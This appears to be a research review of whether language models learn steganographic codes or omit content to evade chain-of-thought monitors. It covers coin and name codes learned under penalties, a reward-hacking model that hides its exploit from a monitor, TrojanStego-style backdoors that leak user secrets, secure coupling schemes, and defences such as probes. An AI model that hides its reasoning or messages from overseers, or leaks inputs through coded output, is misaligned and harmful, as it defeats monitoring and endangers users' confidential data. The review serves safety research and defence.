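All these codes are fixed substitutions without a key, the weakest kind of code. Eve can easily break the coin code because she can read the question and work out the correct side after every flip. If she suspects that two letters stand for the two sides, she can test this with six flips. Random letters would fit one of the two possible assignments with a probability of 1 in 32, or 1 in 2,048 after six more flips.

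Skaf and colleagues call the reasoning steganographic because, under their definition, reasoning qualifies if the model relies on it to reach its answer and a particular monitor fails to detect it. By the standards of Cachin or of Hopper and colleagues, a line such as "Flip 1: R" hides very little, because ordinary reasoning about coins doesn't look like that.

### Names that training never penalised

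In a third experiment, Skaf and colleagues tested whether a model learns a list of replacements or a more general rule. They trained GenPRM-7B, a model with seven billion weights, to answer questions about what characters in short stories know and believe. They penalised it for writing certain characters' names in its reasoning. The test stories included names that had never appeared in training. They repeated the experiment ten times and checked samples by hand after every 96 training steps.

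The model began to disguise names almost as soon as the penalty started, including new names that had not been penalised. It used initials, nicknames, lower case, Chinese characters and other replacements. A memorised list would not have covered the new names, so the model must have learned something more like "shorten any name to its initial". Skaf and colleagues worry that penalising something harmless, such as profanity, could similarly teach a model to disguise reasoning that matters for safety.

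A rule that applies to every name is still an unkeyed substitution, and some of these rules worked poorly even for the model. Two printed samples look more like damaged reasoning than a working code. In one, from an early run, j stands for both Julia and Joshua. In the other, the model treats the name in the question as a typo and answers about a different character.

The evidence that the model needed its disguised names is also weaker. It could already answer many of the questions before training, and the researchers did not repeat the test with supplied letters. However, they report that its scores fell when names almost disappeared from the reasoning and recovered as the replacements became common, which suggests that the replacements helped. The model also never completely stopped using names.

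Such codes can start by accident from an instruction in the prompt. In early runs, the prompt asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began to write characters' names in lower case too, which the monitor did not count. Later in training it switched to initials. The researchers removed the instruction to study codes that came from the penalty alone.

### Why training finds simple codes first

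In the simplest policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning, each update moves the weights in the direction

(1/N) Σ r(yᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ),

where y₁ to y_N are the sampled outputs, r(y) is the reward for an output, usually measured from the average, and π(y) is the probability that the model assigns to it. An output outside the sample adds nothing to the sum, however large its reward would have been.

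Suppose a code requires six unusual choices, each with an independent probability of 0.05, and receives no reward until all six are made. The model will produce it on average once in 64 million (20⁶) outputs. Each batch in the coin experiment contained 256 outputs, so the code would appear about once in 250,000 batches. A code that requires only one substitution, also with a probability of 0.05, would appear about 13 times per batch.

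This explains why the multiplication runs succeeded so easily. A pretrained model already has a fair chance of writing "times" where it usually writes an asterisk, and it knows what "times" means. The three multiplication runs converged in one to two hours, while only one of three coin runs converged in six hours on the same hardware.

The coin code should have been easier than the six-choice example, because the penalty counts each banned letter separately. The MATS researchers were surprised that the reward stalled while the model wrote "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", since changing a single letter would have reduced the penalty. The reward formula may explain the stall, although the researchers do not suggest this. The penalty is 1 − e^(−0.075n), and every H or T adds 0.8 to n. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. For a problem with six flips, this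 gives the following rewards.

| What the model writes | Accuracy | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| H or T for every flip | 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| No record of the coin, then a guess | 50% | 0 | 0.55 |
| One new letter, always understood | 100% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| One new letter, sometimes misread | 90% | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Six new letters, always understood | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

Reasoning in a complete code brings far more reward than plain reasoning, but adopting the first new letter adds only 0.04. If using that letter lowers the model's accuracy by more than about five percentage points, the total reward falls. The model therefore has to interpret the new letter almost perfectly from the start. Alice and Bob faced a similar problem, because a change by one helped only if the other could already follow it.

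The model may also have written new letters very rarely. Training on a narrow task makes a model's outputs nearly identical, and the researchers saw this happen in early failed runs. If an unfamiliar letter has a probability of one in 100,000 at each flip, and each batch has 256 answers with six flips each, the letter will appear in only about one batch in 65. To counter this, the researchers rewarded varied outputs, let the model learn the task before they applied any penalty, and introduced the penalties in stages. They did not test which of these measures were necessary.

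Skaf and colleagues report two experiments that support the idea that the model's main difficulty was finding the code. When the prompt told the model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned quickly and reliably. When the researchers inserted ready-made coded solutions into the training batches, learning became faster as their share rose from zero to 10%. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because good examples would speed up most kinds of training. The researchers describe their evidence as weak but promising. Quick trials with a model of seven billion weights gave similar results to the smaller model.

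The monitor was also so easy to evade that training did not push the model towards arbitrary codes. In a logic puzzle about invented creatures, the researchers banned the word "tumpus", and the model started to misspell it as "tumpsus". A penalty for banned strings falls to zero as soon as the strings are gone, so strong encryption would have earned no more reward than the misspelling.

Larger training runs sample far more outputs, so the exploration barrier depends on scale. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* guesses that reinforcement learning for one recent OpenAI model might have involved ten trillion tokens. If each output had 10,000 tokens, that would be a billion outputs, and the six-choice code would appear in about 16 of them. A code with twelve such choices would still have less than one chance in a million of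 appearing at all. These calculations treat the choices as independent, which underestimates the probability of a procedure the model already knows, because its first steps make the later ones likely.

### Earlier attempts to train a hidden signal

Before the work of Skaf and colleagues, Fabien Roger's *Some negative steganography results* described two failed attempts to teach language models to hide a single bit. In the first, GPT-2-large continued film reviews that the prompt had labelled "red" or "blue". A second network read each review without the label and guessed the colour, and GPT-2-large was rewarded for the second network's accuracy. The two trained together for 200 steps on batches of 128, but the second network never did better than chance.

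Roger also ran a version in which he first trained the model on reviews that sometimes contained words related to their colour. The pair then learned to use those words more and more. Reinforcement learning could amplify this existing signal, but it didn't create one when the red and blue reviews looked alike. In that case the second network has nothing to learn from and can only guess, so the first model receives no useful reward.

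Ryan Greenblatt ran the second experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to signal whether the user was over or under 40. He repeatedly trained the model on answers where a classifier had guessed the age group correctly and GPT-4-Turbo had seen no obvious hint. The classifier's accuracy stayed close to 50%. When he allowed obvious hints, it rose above 70%.

These failures are weak evidence that hidden codes are hard to learn. Roger describes them as quick experiments by someone without much expertise in reinforcement learning, and expects better training to succeed. A commenter pointed out that neither experiment had a positive control, a case in which the same method did produce a hidden code, so the failures could be due to a fault in the training. In October 2024, Roger added a note that *Hidden in Plain Text* had obtained positive results in similar experiments, with codes that people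 could easily understand. In later preliminary work, open models learned through reinforcement to pass hidden messages of up to 4 bits, with at most 60% accuracy. Guessing a 4-bit message would succeed about 6% of the time if all 16 possibilities were equally likely.

### A language model as the monitor

A language model used as a monitor is harder to evade than a list of penalised strings. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with GPT-5-mini as the monitor. The monitor rated each answer from 1 to 10 on whether any part of it seemed to serve a purpose unrelated to the task. Qwen's main reward was its accuracy on a hidden task, multiplied by a factor that fell from 1 at the lowest rating to 0.1 at the highest.

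The hidden task resembled the coin problem. The model had to keep track of one bit through a series of instructions to change it or leave it alone, and record the bit after each instruction. Schulz and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

- In steganographic messaging, the prompt supplies the bits, and the model only has to hide them in an ordinary answer to a maths question.
- In encoded reasoning, the model works out the bits and writes them in an unreadable format, but does not have to make the text look ordinary.
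- In steganographic reasoning, the model works out the bits while it hides them in an ordinary answer.

Skaf and colleagues' coin code is the closest to encoded reasoning. Schulz and colleagues described a code in the prompt in one set of runs. In another set, the model had to design its own code, and a fresh copy of the model decoded the results from the output and a description of the code.

| | Code described in the prompt, 5 bits | Code designed by the model, 10 bits |
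|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Nearly 100%, almost immediately | 98% within 100 training steps |
| Steganographic messaging | Nearly 100% after about 100 training steps | 99% within 140 training steps |
| Steganographic reasoning | 69% at training step 760 | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |

Guessing would get 50% of the bits right. A model that worked out the first two of five bits internally and guessed the other three would average 70%, close to the measured 69%. The accuracy at each position supports this explanation. The trained model always recorded the first bit correctly but was near chance from the third onwards. It had evidently learned to write down a little of what it could calculate without notes, but not to use the hidden text as notes.

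Steganographic messaging succeeded under the same penalty, so the monitor does not account for the difference. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has to do too much in one pass through the network. To produce the next token, it must read the last hidden value, update it, encode the result and continue a sensible answer to the maths question. They did not test this explanation directly.

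One kind of visible task did allow steganographic reasoning. The model had to try a series of arbitrary selections to solve a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to pack without exceeding a weight limit. It was prompted to record each hidden bit by including or leaving out the first item. With nine bits, accuracy reached 100% within about 20 training steps, and the monitor became less suspicious as training went on. The code did not interfere with the visible work because the selections were supposed to be arbitrary. Schulz and colleagues point out that AI agents make many such choices in their normal work, such as variable names, and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to them.

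In that run, the researchers rewarded every correctly recorded bit. They then repeated the experiment, rewarding only a correct final value. The 35-billion-weight model stayed at chance for all 40 training steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is about eleven times larger, gave the correct final value every time by step 30. Its hidden record also became fully accurate, although no reward depended on it, because the model had learned to keep the record to help it reach the answer. Its answers had an average suspicion rating of 5.2, higher than in the earlier run, but the rating was still falling when training stopped.

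To check that the models used their notes, Schulz and colleagues altered one recorded bit and let the model continue. Beyond the first three or four positions, the models trained on knapsack problems carried the error forward. The researchers consider this good evidence but not conclusive, because an altered record is unlike anything in the models' training.

None of these runs shows a penalty producing a hidden code by itself, because the prompts either described the code or asked the model to design one. The codes also had no key. In the knapsack runs, a monitor that checks for the rule and has the full prompt can compute the nine hidden bits and compare them with the nine selections. Unrelated selections would have a 1 in 512 chance of matching all nine. A low suspicion rating means only that the text looked normal to a reader unfamiliar with the code.

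The models may have failed because they never sampled a working example, or because they could not carry out the task at all. To separate these causes, Schulz and colleagues trained six models, with 30 to 975 billion weights, directly on correct examples, so the models did not need to find the code themselves. Steganographic reasoning still did not succeed within the training budget in five of eleven combinations of model and task. In the other six, it took between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as messaging. On one task, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 500 steps for messaging and 10,200 for reasoning, and it did not get a single full sequence right in the first 4,300 steps of the reasoning run.

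Models learn a simple letter code almost at once when the prompt suggests one, so exploration is a good explanation for their trouble with such codes. Reasoning inside ordinary text is hard to carry out as well as to discover, at least for these models. Schulz and colleagues could not afford to apply reinforcement learning to the strongest models available, and in their knapsack comparison the larger model succeeded where the smaller one failed.

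### Reasoning that leaves the text

A model can also satisfy a monitor without using a code, by leaving the penalised content out of its reasoning. Skaf and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The model may do the necessary calculation internally, so the particular words it writes no longer matter, or its written reasoning may become empty or irrelevant.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, produced a clear example with a Qwen model of seven billion weights. They trained it on difficult maths problems with a deliberate flaw in the scoring, which gave any negative number the same reward as the correct answer. A second language model read the reasoning and penalised signs that the first was exploiting the flaw. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine attempt at the problem and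 then give a negative number anyway. It needed no hidden notes for this, because putting a minus sign in front of a number takes no planning. (Their coin-flip run is a different case, because it added a reward for codewords.)

Information theory makes the difference between a code and an omission exact. Let X be the question, Z the written reasoning, and Y the fact that the monitor wants to know, such as whether the answer exploits the flaw. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y to someone who already has the question. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise the accuracy of even an ideal monitor by at most

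√(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

If the reasoning carries no information about Y, no monitor can gain anything by reading it. If it carries about 0.007 bits, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. With a code, the information is still in the text, but a practical monitor may or may not be able to extract it.

Anwar and colleagues use "information gap" to mean a monitor's failure to interpret the reasoning correctly. They show that the gap disappears if the monitor predicts the answer using the monitored model's own weights, which the developer has. But a copy of the model cannot recover information that the reasoning never contained, so an omission can be harder to deal with than a letter code.

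Developers have sometimes put this kind of pressure on large models by mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models, the models scoring outputs could see the written reasoning. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research reviewed the work and agreed that a large effect was unlikely. It also reported a similar mistake at Anthropic, where the reasoning was visible in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three models.

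Redwood Research also described a possible effect that OpenAI's tests would miss. If a model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected outputs and received a lower score each time, it could learn to stop mentioning them while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. This omission would require no code, and it would be easy to learn because the model already produces many outputs that do not mention such goals.

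In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the decline as a decrease in how much incriminating information the reasoning contains. The model could have caused this just by leaving information out, so the result does not show that it learned a code. OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

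## Training a language model on a secure hiding scheme supplied by its designers

*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* reports that giving models an explicit algorithm markedly increased how much they could conceal. Designers can also supply a scheme that has a security proof, either by writing it into the loss or by giving the model examples to imitate. This shows how much of a secure scheme gradient training can put into a network's weights and how much of the security survives, but it does not test whether training can discover such a scheme.

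### Hiding a bit without changing the odds

The most efficient scheme of this kind uses a minimum-entropy coupling, which *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2023) applied to the output of generative models. A coupling of two distributions is a table of joint probabilities whose row totals give one distribution and whose column totals give the other. Here the rows are the possible messages and the columns are the possible next tokens.

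Suppose Alice wants to send one random bit, and the language model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Message 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

To send 0, Alice outputs the first token. To send 1, she picks the second or third token at random in the ratio 3 to 2. Bob can tell the bit from the token, but the three tokens appear exactly as often as they would without a message. The divergence from ordinary text is therefore zero, which meets Cachin's standard for perfect hiding.

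Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method of hiding random bits is perfectly secure in this sense if and only if it comes from a coupling. The proof is short because both conditions mean that the column totals match the ordinary distribution. But not every coupling is useful. If both rows of the table contained 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, the totals would still be right, but the token would carry no information about the message.

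The information that the token S carries about the message X is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S),

where H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Perfect security fixes the first two terms, so the best coupling is the one with the smallest joint entropy H(X, S). In the table, H(X) is 1, and H(S) and H(X, S) are both 1.485, so the token carries one full bit. In the useless version, H(X, S) is 2.485 and the token carries nothing.

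Longer messages can use more of the available randomness. With a two-bit message, Alice could output the first token for 00 and 01 and the second for 10. For 11, she would output the second token a fifth of the time and the third otherwise. The tokens' overall probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the token she sends now carries about 1.3 bits. Bob needs later tokens to distinguish 00 from 01. No method can exceed 1.485 bits here, and the limit is much lower when the model is confident. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the choice between them can depend only weakly on a random message bit, so the token carries about 0.11 bits.

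Finding the lowest joint entropy exactly is computationally hard in general, but fast approximations come within one bit of it and still keep the totals exact. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues divided the message into blocks and, at each step, used one of these approximations to couple the next token with the block that Bob would be most uncertain about. Bob repeats the calculation and updates his estimate after each token. In their tests, which included GPT-2, the measured divergence was about as small as the computer's numerical precision allowed, and fewer than one bit in a million arrived wrong.

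Bob can recover the hidden message only if he computes the same probabilities as Alice. *STEALTH* (2026) points out that different hardware gives slightly different values, and that the variation is largest for mid-range probabilities. These occur at the uncertain steps where most of the message is hidden.

### What the coupling leaves to the key

The coupling in the example works only if 0 and 1 are equally likely. If 80% of Alice's bits were 0, the first token would appear 80% of the time instead of 50%, and Eve would soon notice. The coupling also doesn't keep the message secret, because anyone who has the model can rebuild the table and read the bits.

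Schroeder de Witt and colleagues deal with both problems in a separate first step, in which Alice uses her key to turn the message into uniformly random bits, for example by XORing it with a one-time pad. Eve can then decode every text the model produces, but she gets random bits whether or not Alice has hidden a message. Because Alice applies the key before the language model is involved, the coupling only has to encode random bits as text.

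*STEALTH* lists this scheme with two others, Meteor and Discop, as secure against every efficient observer. In all three, a separate program controls how tokens are drawn from the model's probabilities, and the model's weights don't have to change.

### A coupling trained into the weights

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes an attempt to move the coupling into the network. The researchers added a few trainable transformer layers to a frozen language model and trained those layers on the minimum-entropy coupling objective, calling the result MEC-LLM. The paper's abstract is on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, apparently as a 2026 workshop paper. If so, it probably had a lighter review than papers in the main proceedings.

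MEC-LLM hides uniformly random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token, so a secret fits into roughly 71 tokens, or a short paragraph. The researchers used AUC to measure how well classifiers could detect the hiding, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. They also measured the bit error rate, the share of hidden bits that the receiver gets wrong.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting hidden messages from features of the text | AUC 0.62 |
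| Detecting them from the model's output logits | AUC 1.00 |
| Bit error rate | 12.8% |
| Bit error rate after Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the text | 48.7% |

An AUC of 0.62 means that if Eve receives one text with a message and one without, she picks the one with the message 62% of the time. That is well short of reliable detection, but her advantage over guessing is not negligible, and a better classifier might increase it.

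The leak adds up over many texts. If the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed and the texts are independent, Eve can reach an AUC of about 0.94 by adding the scores from 25 texts, or 0.99 with 60 texts. This requires her to know that either all the texts carry messages or none do, which is a reasonable assumption about the output of a single compromised model. MEC-LLM is therefore not secure by the definitions of Cachin and of Hopper and colleagues, even though an exact solution to its training objective would be secure.

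The error rate also shows that the network only roughly approximates the algorithm, since an average of 16 of the 128 bits arrive wrong. If the errors are independent, an error-correcting code would use more than half of the capacity to correct them, leaving around 0.8 reliable bits per token. Paraphrasing removes almost all of this remaining capacity, a result that held across 13 prompts ranging from minimal edits to structural rewrites. This doesn't count against the scheme's secrecy, because the standard definitions concern an Eve who only observes. The original coupling algorithm isn't guaranteed to survive editing either.

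### Why the logits give the code away

Logits are the scores a network gives every possible next token, and they determine the probabilities a sampler uses to pick one. Anyone who runs the model can record them. The coupling table may explain why a classifier could separate the two cases perfectly using the logits but could barely do so using the text.

Averaged over messages, the three tokens in the example have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For a particular message, a network that had learned the coupling would output either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0.6, 0.4). A reader of the text sees only one sampled token at a time, and these tokens appear with the ordinary frequencies. But an observer who sees the probabilities can compare them with the ordinary ones and notice the difference immediately.

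More training could not remove this difference without removing the message. If an ordinary sampler draws each token from the network's probabilities, a token can carry information only if those probabilities depend on the message. By a general result in information theory, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the message-specific probabilities and the ordinary ones must be at least the number of bits the token carries. In the example, the divergence is exactly one bit for each message.

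A separate sampling program leaves the logits unchanged, but moving a perfectly secure scheme into the weights alters them. A developer who records the logits and knows what the unmodified model would have produced can then detect the scheme. This comparison is easy with MEC-LLM because the frozen model remains beneath the added layers. It is harder if someone has changed all the weights and withheld the original model.

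The researchers also built a version in which a trained component generates the payload from secrets in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. But the main results concern random secrets, and a real password or name is not uniformly random. Someone would still have to encrypt it first, and the reported results don't show a network learning to do that.

### Schemes that models can learn from examples

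*StegoBench*, also listed by ICML, compares a wider range of schemes. Its researchers tried to teach language models 18 published ways of hiding messages in text. They used supervised fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on examples of the desired output. The schemes fall into four groups: replacing words, changing the grammar, encoding the message in the structure of the text, and controlling the distribution from which the text is generated.

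Fine-tuning worked when the scheme required only local choices between tokens. The clearest successes were two word-replacement schemes, with bit error rates of 0.7% to 3.2% for one and 0.2% to 1.7% for the other. If errors were independent, a 32-bit message would arrive intact about 94% of the time at the lowest of these rates and 35% at the highest. Schemes that required control of structure or distribution were far less reliable, and several collapsed during training. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and small and mid-sized ones often matched them on the schemes that could be learned.

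This is close to the worst outcome for anyone hoping to train a secure code from examples. Word replacement with a fixed list of pairs has the same weaknesses as the big/large code. The provably secure schemes all depend on controlling the distribution, which fine-tuning taught least reliably.

The format of the examples may be part of the reason. To follow a coupling, the model has to shift its own next-token probabilities by the right amounts while keeping track of how much of the message is left. An example text contains only the token drawn at each step, not the probabilities it was drawn from. An objective that covers whole distributions gives far more feedback, which may be why MEC-LLM got further. But MEC-LLM also had added layers designed for the purpose, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

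### Learning a keyed function by filling in a table

Watermarking provides a cleaner test of whether a model can learn a signal that depends on a secret key. A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets its owner recognise a model's text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate a teacher whose sampler used such a key. In one of their schemes, the sampler uses the key and the previous token to pick a pseudorandom quarter of the vocabulary, and makes those tokens more likely. The favoured quarter looks arbitrary to anyone without the key, but a detector that has the key can count how many favoured tokens a text contains.

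The student model learned to produce the pattern without a key or a special sampler. For the watermark settings that changed the text most, at least half of the student's samples showed a pattern so strong that the probability of it occurring by chance was less than 1 in 10,000. Watermarks that changed the text less were harder to learn and needed more data.

This is consistent with the theorem that nobody can learn a pseudorandom function from examples, because the theorem excludes inputs that the learner has already seen. The teacher and student were both Llama 2 models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the favoured quarter depends only on the previous token, there are 32,000 cases to memorise. Training covered about 164 million token positions, an average of more than 5,000 for each case. If the quarter depends on the previous two tokens, there are about a billion cases, and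 most never come up in training. Gu and colleagues found that learnability was already lower with two tokens, which fits this count of cases, although they do not give it as the explanation.

The student therefore learned a lookup table for one fixed key. It could not have used a different key without further training, and it would fail on contexts missing from the table. Such a table does not help the sender of a short-key cipher, because the sender's random inputs almost never repeat.

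Training on a reward can also put a keyed signal into a model's weights. *MarkTune* (2025) fine-tunes a model using a secret watermark detector's score as the reward, plus a term that preserves text quality. Earlier watermarks in model weights became easy to detect only when the weights changed so much that text quality fell. Here too, the designers chose the key and the signal, and the reward measured how well the model reproduced the signal.

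### TrojanStego and its fixed rule

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could use such training. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model that looks useful. When someone runs it on confidential material, the model hides part of its input in ordinary-looking answers, and the attacker decodes it from any answers that become public.

The code assigns each token a 0 or 1 according to whether its number in the vocabulary is even or odd. The researchers tested it on secrets of four lower-case letters, written as 32 bits in ASCII. A fully fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion weights reproduced all 32 bits in 87.4% of its answers to familiar prompts. It did no better on secrets it had seen in training (86.5%), so it had learned the rule rather than memorizing answers. Its success rate fell to 56.1% on unfamiliar prompts.

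Like the big/large code, this scheme changes the distribution of the text, because random bits select each group of tokens equally often. When the required group contains no natural word, the model has to write something odd. Annotators mentioned strange spellings and capital letters.

Three annotators compared pairs of answers, one from a compromised model and one from a clean one. A majority of them identified the compromised answer 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When they judged answers one at a time, they were right 79% to 84% of the time. For Llama, they recognised 63% of the compromised answers and 97% of the clean ones. The annotators knew that some of the answers were compromised, and Meier and colleagues reasonably expect ordinary users to attribute a misspelling to a poor model.

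An analyst who suspects the rule can test for it without annotators. In ASCII, every lower-case letter begins with the bits 011, so 12 of the 32 bits are the same for every secret. If even and odd tokens were equally common in ordinary text, all 12 would match by chance in only one answer in 4,096. A single matching answer would thus be strong evidence of the code, and the analyst could then read the secret. Encrypting the secret first would remove this pattern, but the model had no key and did not learn to encrypt.

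Models can also lose this ability when later training does not reinforce it. After the researchers fine-tuned the compromised models on about 1,500 ordinary examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and no secret was transmitted intact. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50%, the same as guessing. Watermarks trained into the weights also fade. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the most durable method detected 70% of watermarked texts after 300 steps of further fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

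### A code drawn from the model's own geometry

In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (ICML 2026), Westphal, Navaie and Rosas tried to make the TrojanStego code harder to read. They defined recoverability as the accuracy of the best classifier that tries to decode without the key, and measured it for two steps, recovering the bits from the tokens and recovering the secret from the bits. TrojanStego was 100% recoverable at both steps.

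Their replacement uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens. Each token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where tokens with related uses tend to lie near each other. A random seed, which the attacker keeps secret, determines a plane that cuts the space in half. Tokens on one side stand for 0 and those on the other for 1. The researchers also tried deriving each letter's bits from such planes instead of from ASCII.

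The table gives the share of secrets with all 32 bits correct. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning.

| Model | Even/odd tokens, ASCII letters | Plane for tokens, ASCII letters | Planes for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, LoRA | 17% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 8B, all weights | 41% | 59% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA | 24% | 43% | 38% |
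| Ministral 8B, all weights | 63% | 78% | 57% |
| Llama 70B, LoRA, different prompts | 9% | 15% | 19% |

The plane was usually easier to learn than the even/odd rule, presumably because a token's number in the vocabulary has nothing to do with how the model uses it. But on another set of prompts, the fully trained Ministral model did no better with the plane, and the LoRA version did worse. The even/odd baselines were also low. A fully trained Llama model reached 41% here, while Meier and colleagues had reported 87.4%. The studies used different versions of Llama and different training details, but the comparison suggests that better training could matter as much as a better code.

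### How hard the geometric code is to break

Westphal and colleagues' classifiers did worse against the plane than against the even/odd rule, but this is weak evidence of security. The seed is fixed before training and each token always stands for the same bit, so the code is still a fixed substitution with no fresh key. The dictionary is long because it has an entry for each token, but the geometry makes missing entries easier to guess.

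A defender who runs the model can put secrets of her own choice in the prompt, as in a chosen-plaintext attack. If she knows that the letters are in ASCII, each token in the answer gives her one labelled point. She can then use linear programming to find a plane that separates the 0s from the 1s, which is efficient when the labels are correct. The model's occasional errors make this harder, but she can collect as many answers as she wants. If the letters' codes are also secret, she has to work those out too, though there are only 26 letters.

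The classifiers that measured recoverability could not easily make this attack. Some used embeddings that the researchers had first compressed to 50 numbers per token, whereas Llama 8B uses 4,096. A random plane depends on all the dimensions, so the compression probably discarded most of what a classifier needed. The other classifiers received only each token's index in the vocabulary, which contains almost no information about the geometry. Much of the scheme's apparent strength may be due to the choice of attacker, as with the eavesdropping networks that failed against three rounds of DES.

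The experiments used 42 as the seed. An analyst who knew the method could quickly try 42 and a million other small seeds, checking each against a few known secrets. A real attacker could defeat this search by choosing a long random seed, but that would not prevent the analyst from searching for the plane itself.

### Looking for the code inside the model

Westphal and colleagues argue that comparing a suspect model's output distribution with the original's is a poor way to detect such codes, because any fine-tuning shifts the distribution. They prove a lower limit on the shift a code needs when the model always outputs the most likely token. In their example, ten hidden bits per token require a divergence of only 0.038 bits, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal effects of fine-tuning.

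That example is too favourable to the attacker. Ten bits per token require 1,024 groups of tokens, one for each value. The calculation assumes that the required token has a probability of 0.3 whichever group it comes from, which is impossible because the probabilities of all the tokens must add up to 1. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the other 1,022 groups share the remaining 0.2 equally, the same formula gives about 1.8 bits per token, nearly fifty times the example's figure. The general point is sounder for small payloads, where the shift can be modest and a defender may not have the original model for comparison.

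Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, worked better. A model about to write a token for 0 or 1 must have computed which one it needs, so the bit should be present somewhere in its activations. In the final layer, probes usually predicted 95% to 100% of the bits in the compromised models, compared with about 60% in the originals. This test assumes that the defender knows the code. A second probe, which doesn't require the code, was trained to recover the secret directly, and it also did better on the compromised models at the final layer.

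Training only on the hidden messages damaged the models' general abilities, so the researchers also tested models trained on a mixture of hidden messages and ordinary answers. The probes still predicted at least 96% of the bits in 15 of 16 cases, so the signal did not depend on that damage.

For a harder test, they XORed the secret's bits with a mask computed from the secret itself. Bob could remove the mask only if he already knew the secret, so this is not encryption, but it tests whether a defender can detect hidden output that nobody can decode. When the letters were in ASCII, probes predicted 99% of the bits in both LoRA models, up from about 65% in the originals. When the letters' codes came from planes, the bit test failed in all four models, but the direct test for the secret still separated all except the fully trained Ministral model from the originals.

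The probes need the model's internal activations, which a developer can access but an outside reader of the text cannot. Westphal and colleagues also expect that training designed for the purpose might teach a model to evade the probes. Their own training rewarded only the correct tokens and never penalised traces that a probe could detect.

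## What a pretrained model already knows, and where its key would come from

If a language model only has to select a cipher it has read about, discovery from random starting weights is the wrong test. The small networks that could not find XOR, and the theorems about searching for parities, concern learners with no prior knowledge. Exploration is also easier for a pretrained model, because it can choose "XOR the message with the key" in a single step and has already learned how to carry it out.

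That knowledge can be detailed enough for a model to contribute to research on AES. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes how Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini used an AI model to improve an attack on AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds. The attack remains impractical and does not affect the full cipher.

### Agreeing on a cipher through success and failure alone

The most direct evidence for this view is the experiment in which Ding and colleagues had language models agree on a cipher. The models' only feedback was success or failure, and their weights did not change. The researchers gave both models the key, and all keys and messages were numbers from 1 to 32.

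Two copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 40% success, or 55% when they could use Python for the arithmetic, and reached 95% within 20 rounds. Without Python, Gemini and Llama 3.3 did worse when paired with each other than either did when paired with a copy of itself. Llama mostly used XOR, while Gemini also succeeded with addition and subtraction, with or without taking a remainder. The prompt helped by instructing the models to choose the procedure that an arbitrary recipient would most likely use.

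The success rate was near one half at the start, so reinforcement learning would have had plenty of working examples to reinforce from the first batch. But it would not have favored secure ones. The experiment had no eavesdropper, so a sender that transmitted the message unchanged and a receiver that repeated it would have scored 100%, and only the instruction to encrypt ruled this out.

Some of the rules that worked do leak information about the message. Suppose that every key and message from 1 to 32 is equally likely. If the sender adds the two without taking a remainder, a signal of 2 can only mean that both are 1. There are 63 possible sums, and an eavesdropper who makes the best guess for each one is right 63 times in 1,024, or 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% for blind guessing. Plain XOR and plain subtraction leak exactly as much. XOR leaks because 32 needs a sixth bit and the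 other numbers don't. Taking the remainder after division by 32 removes the leak, but it doesn't help the receiver, so the feedback did not favour it.

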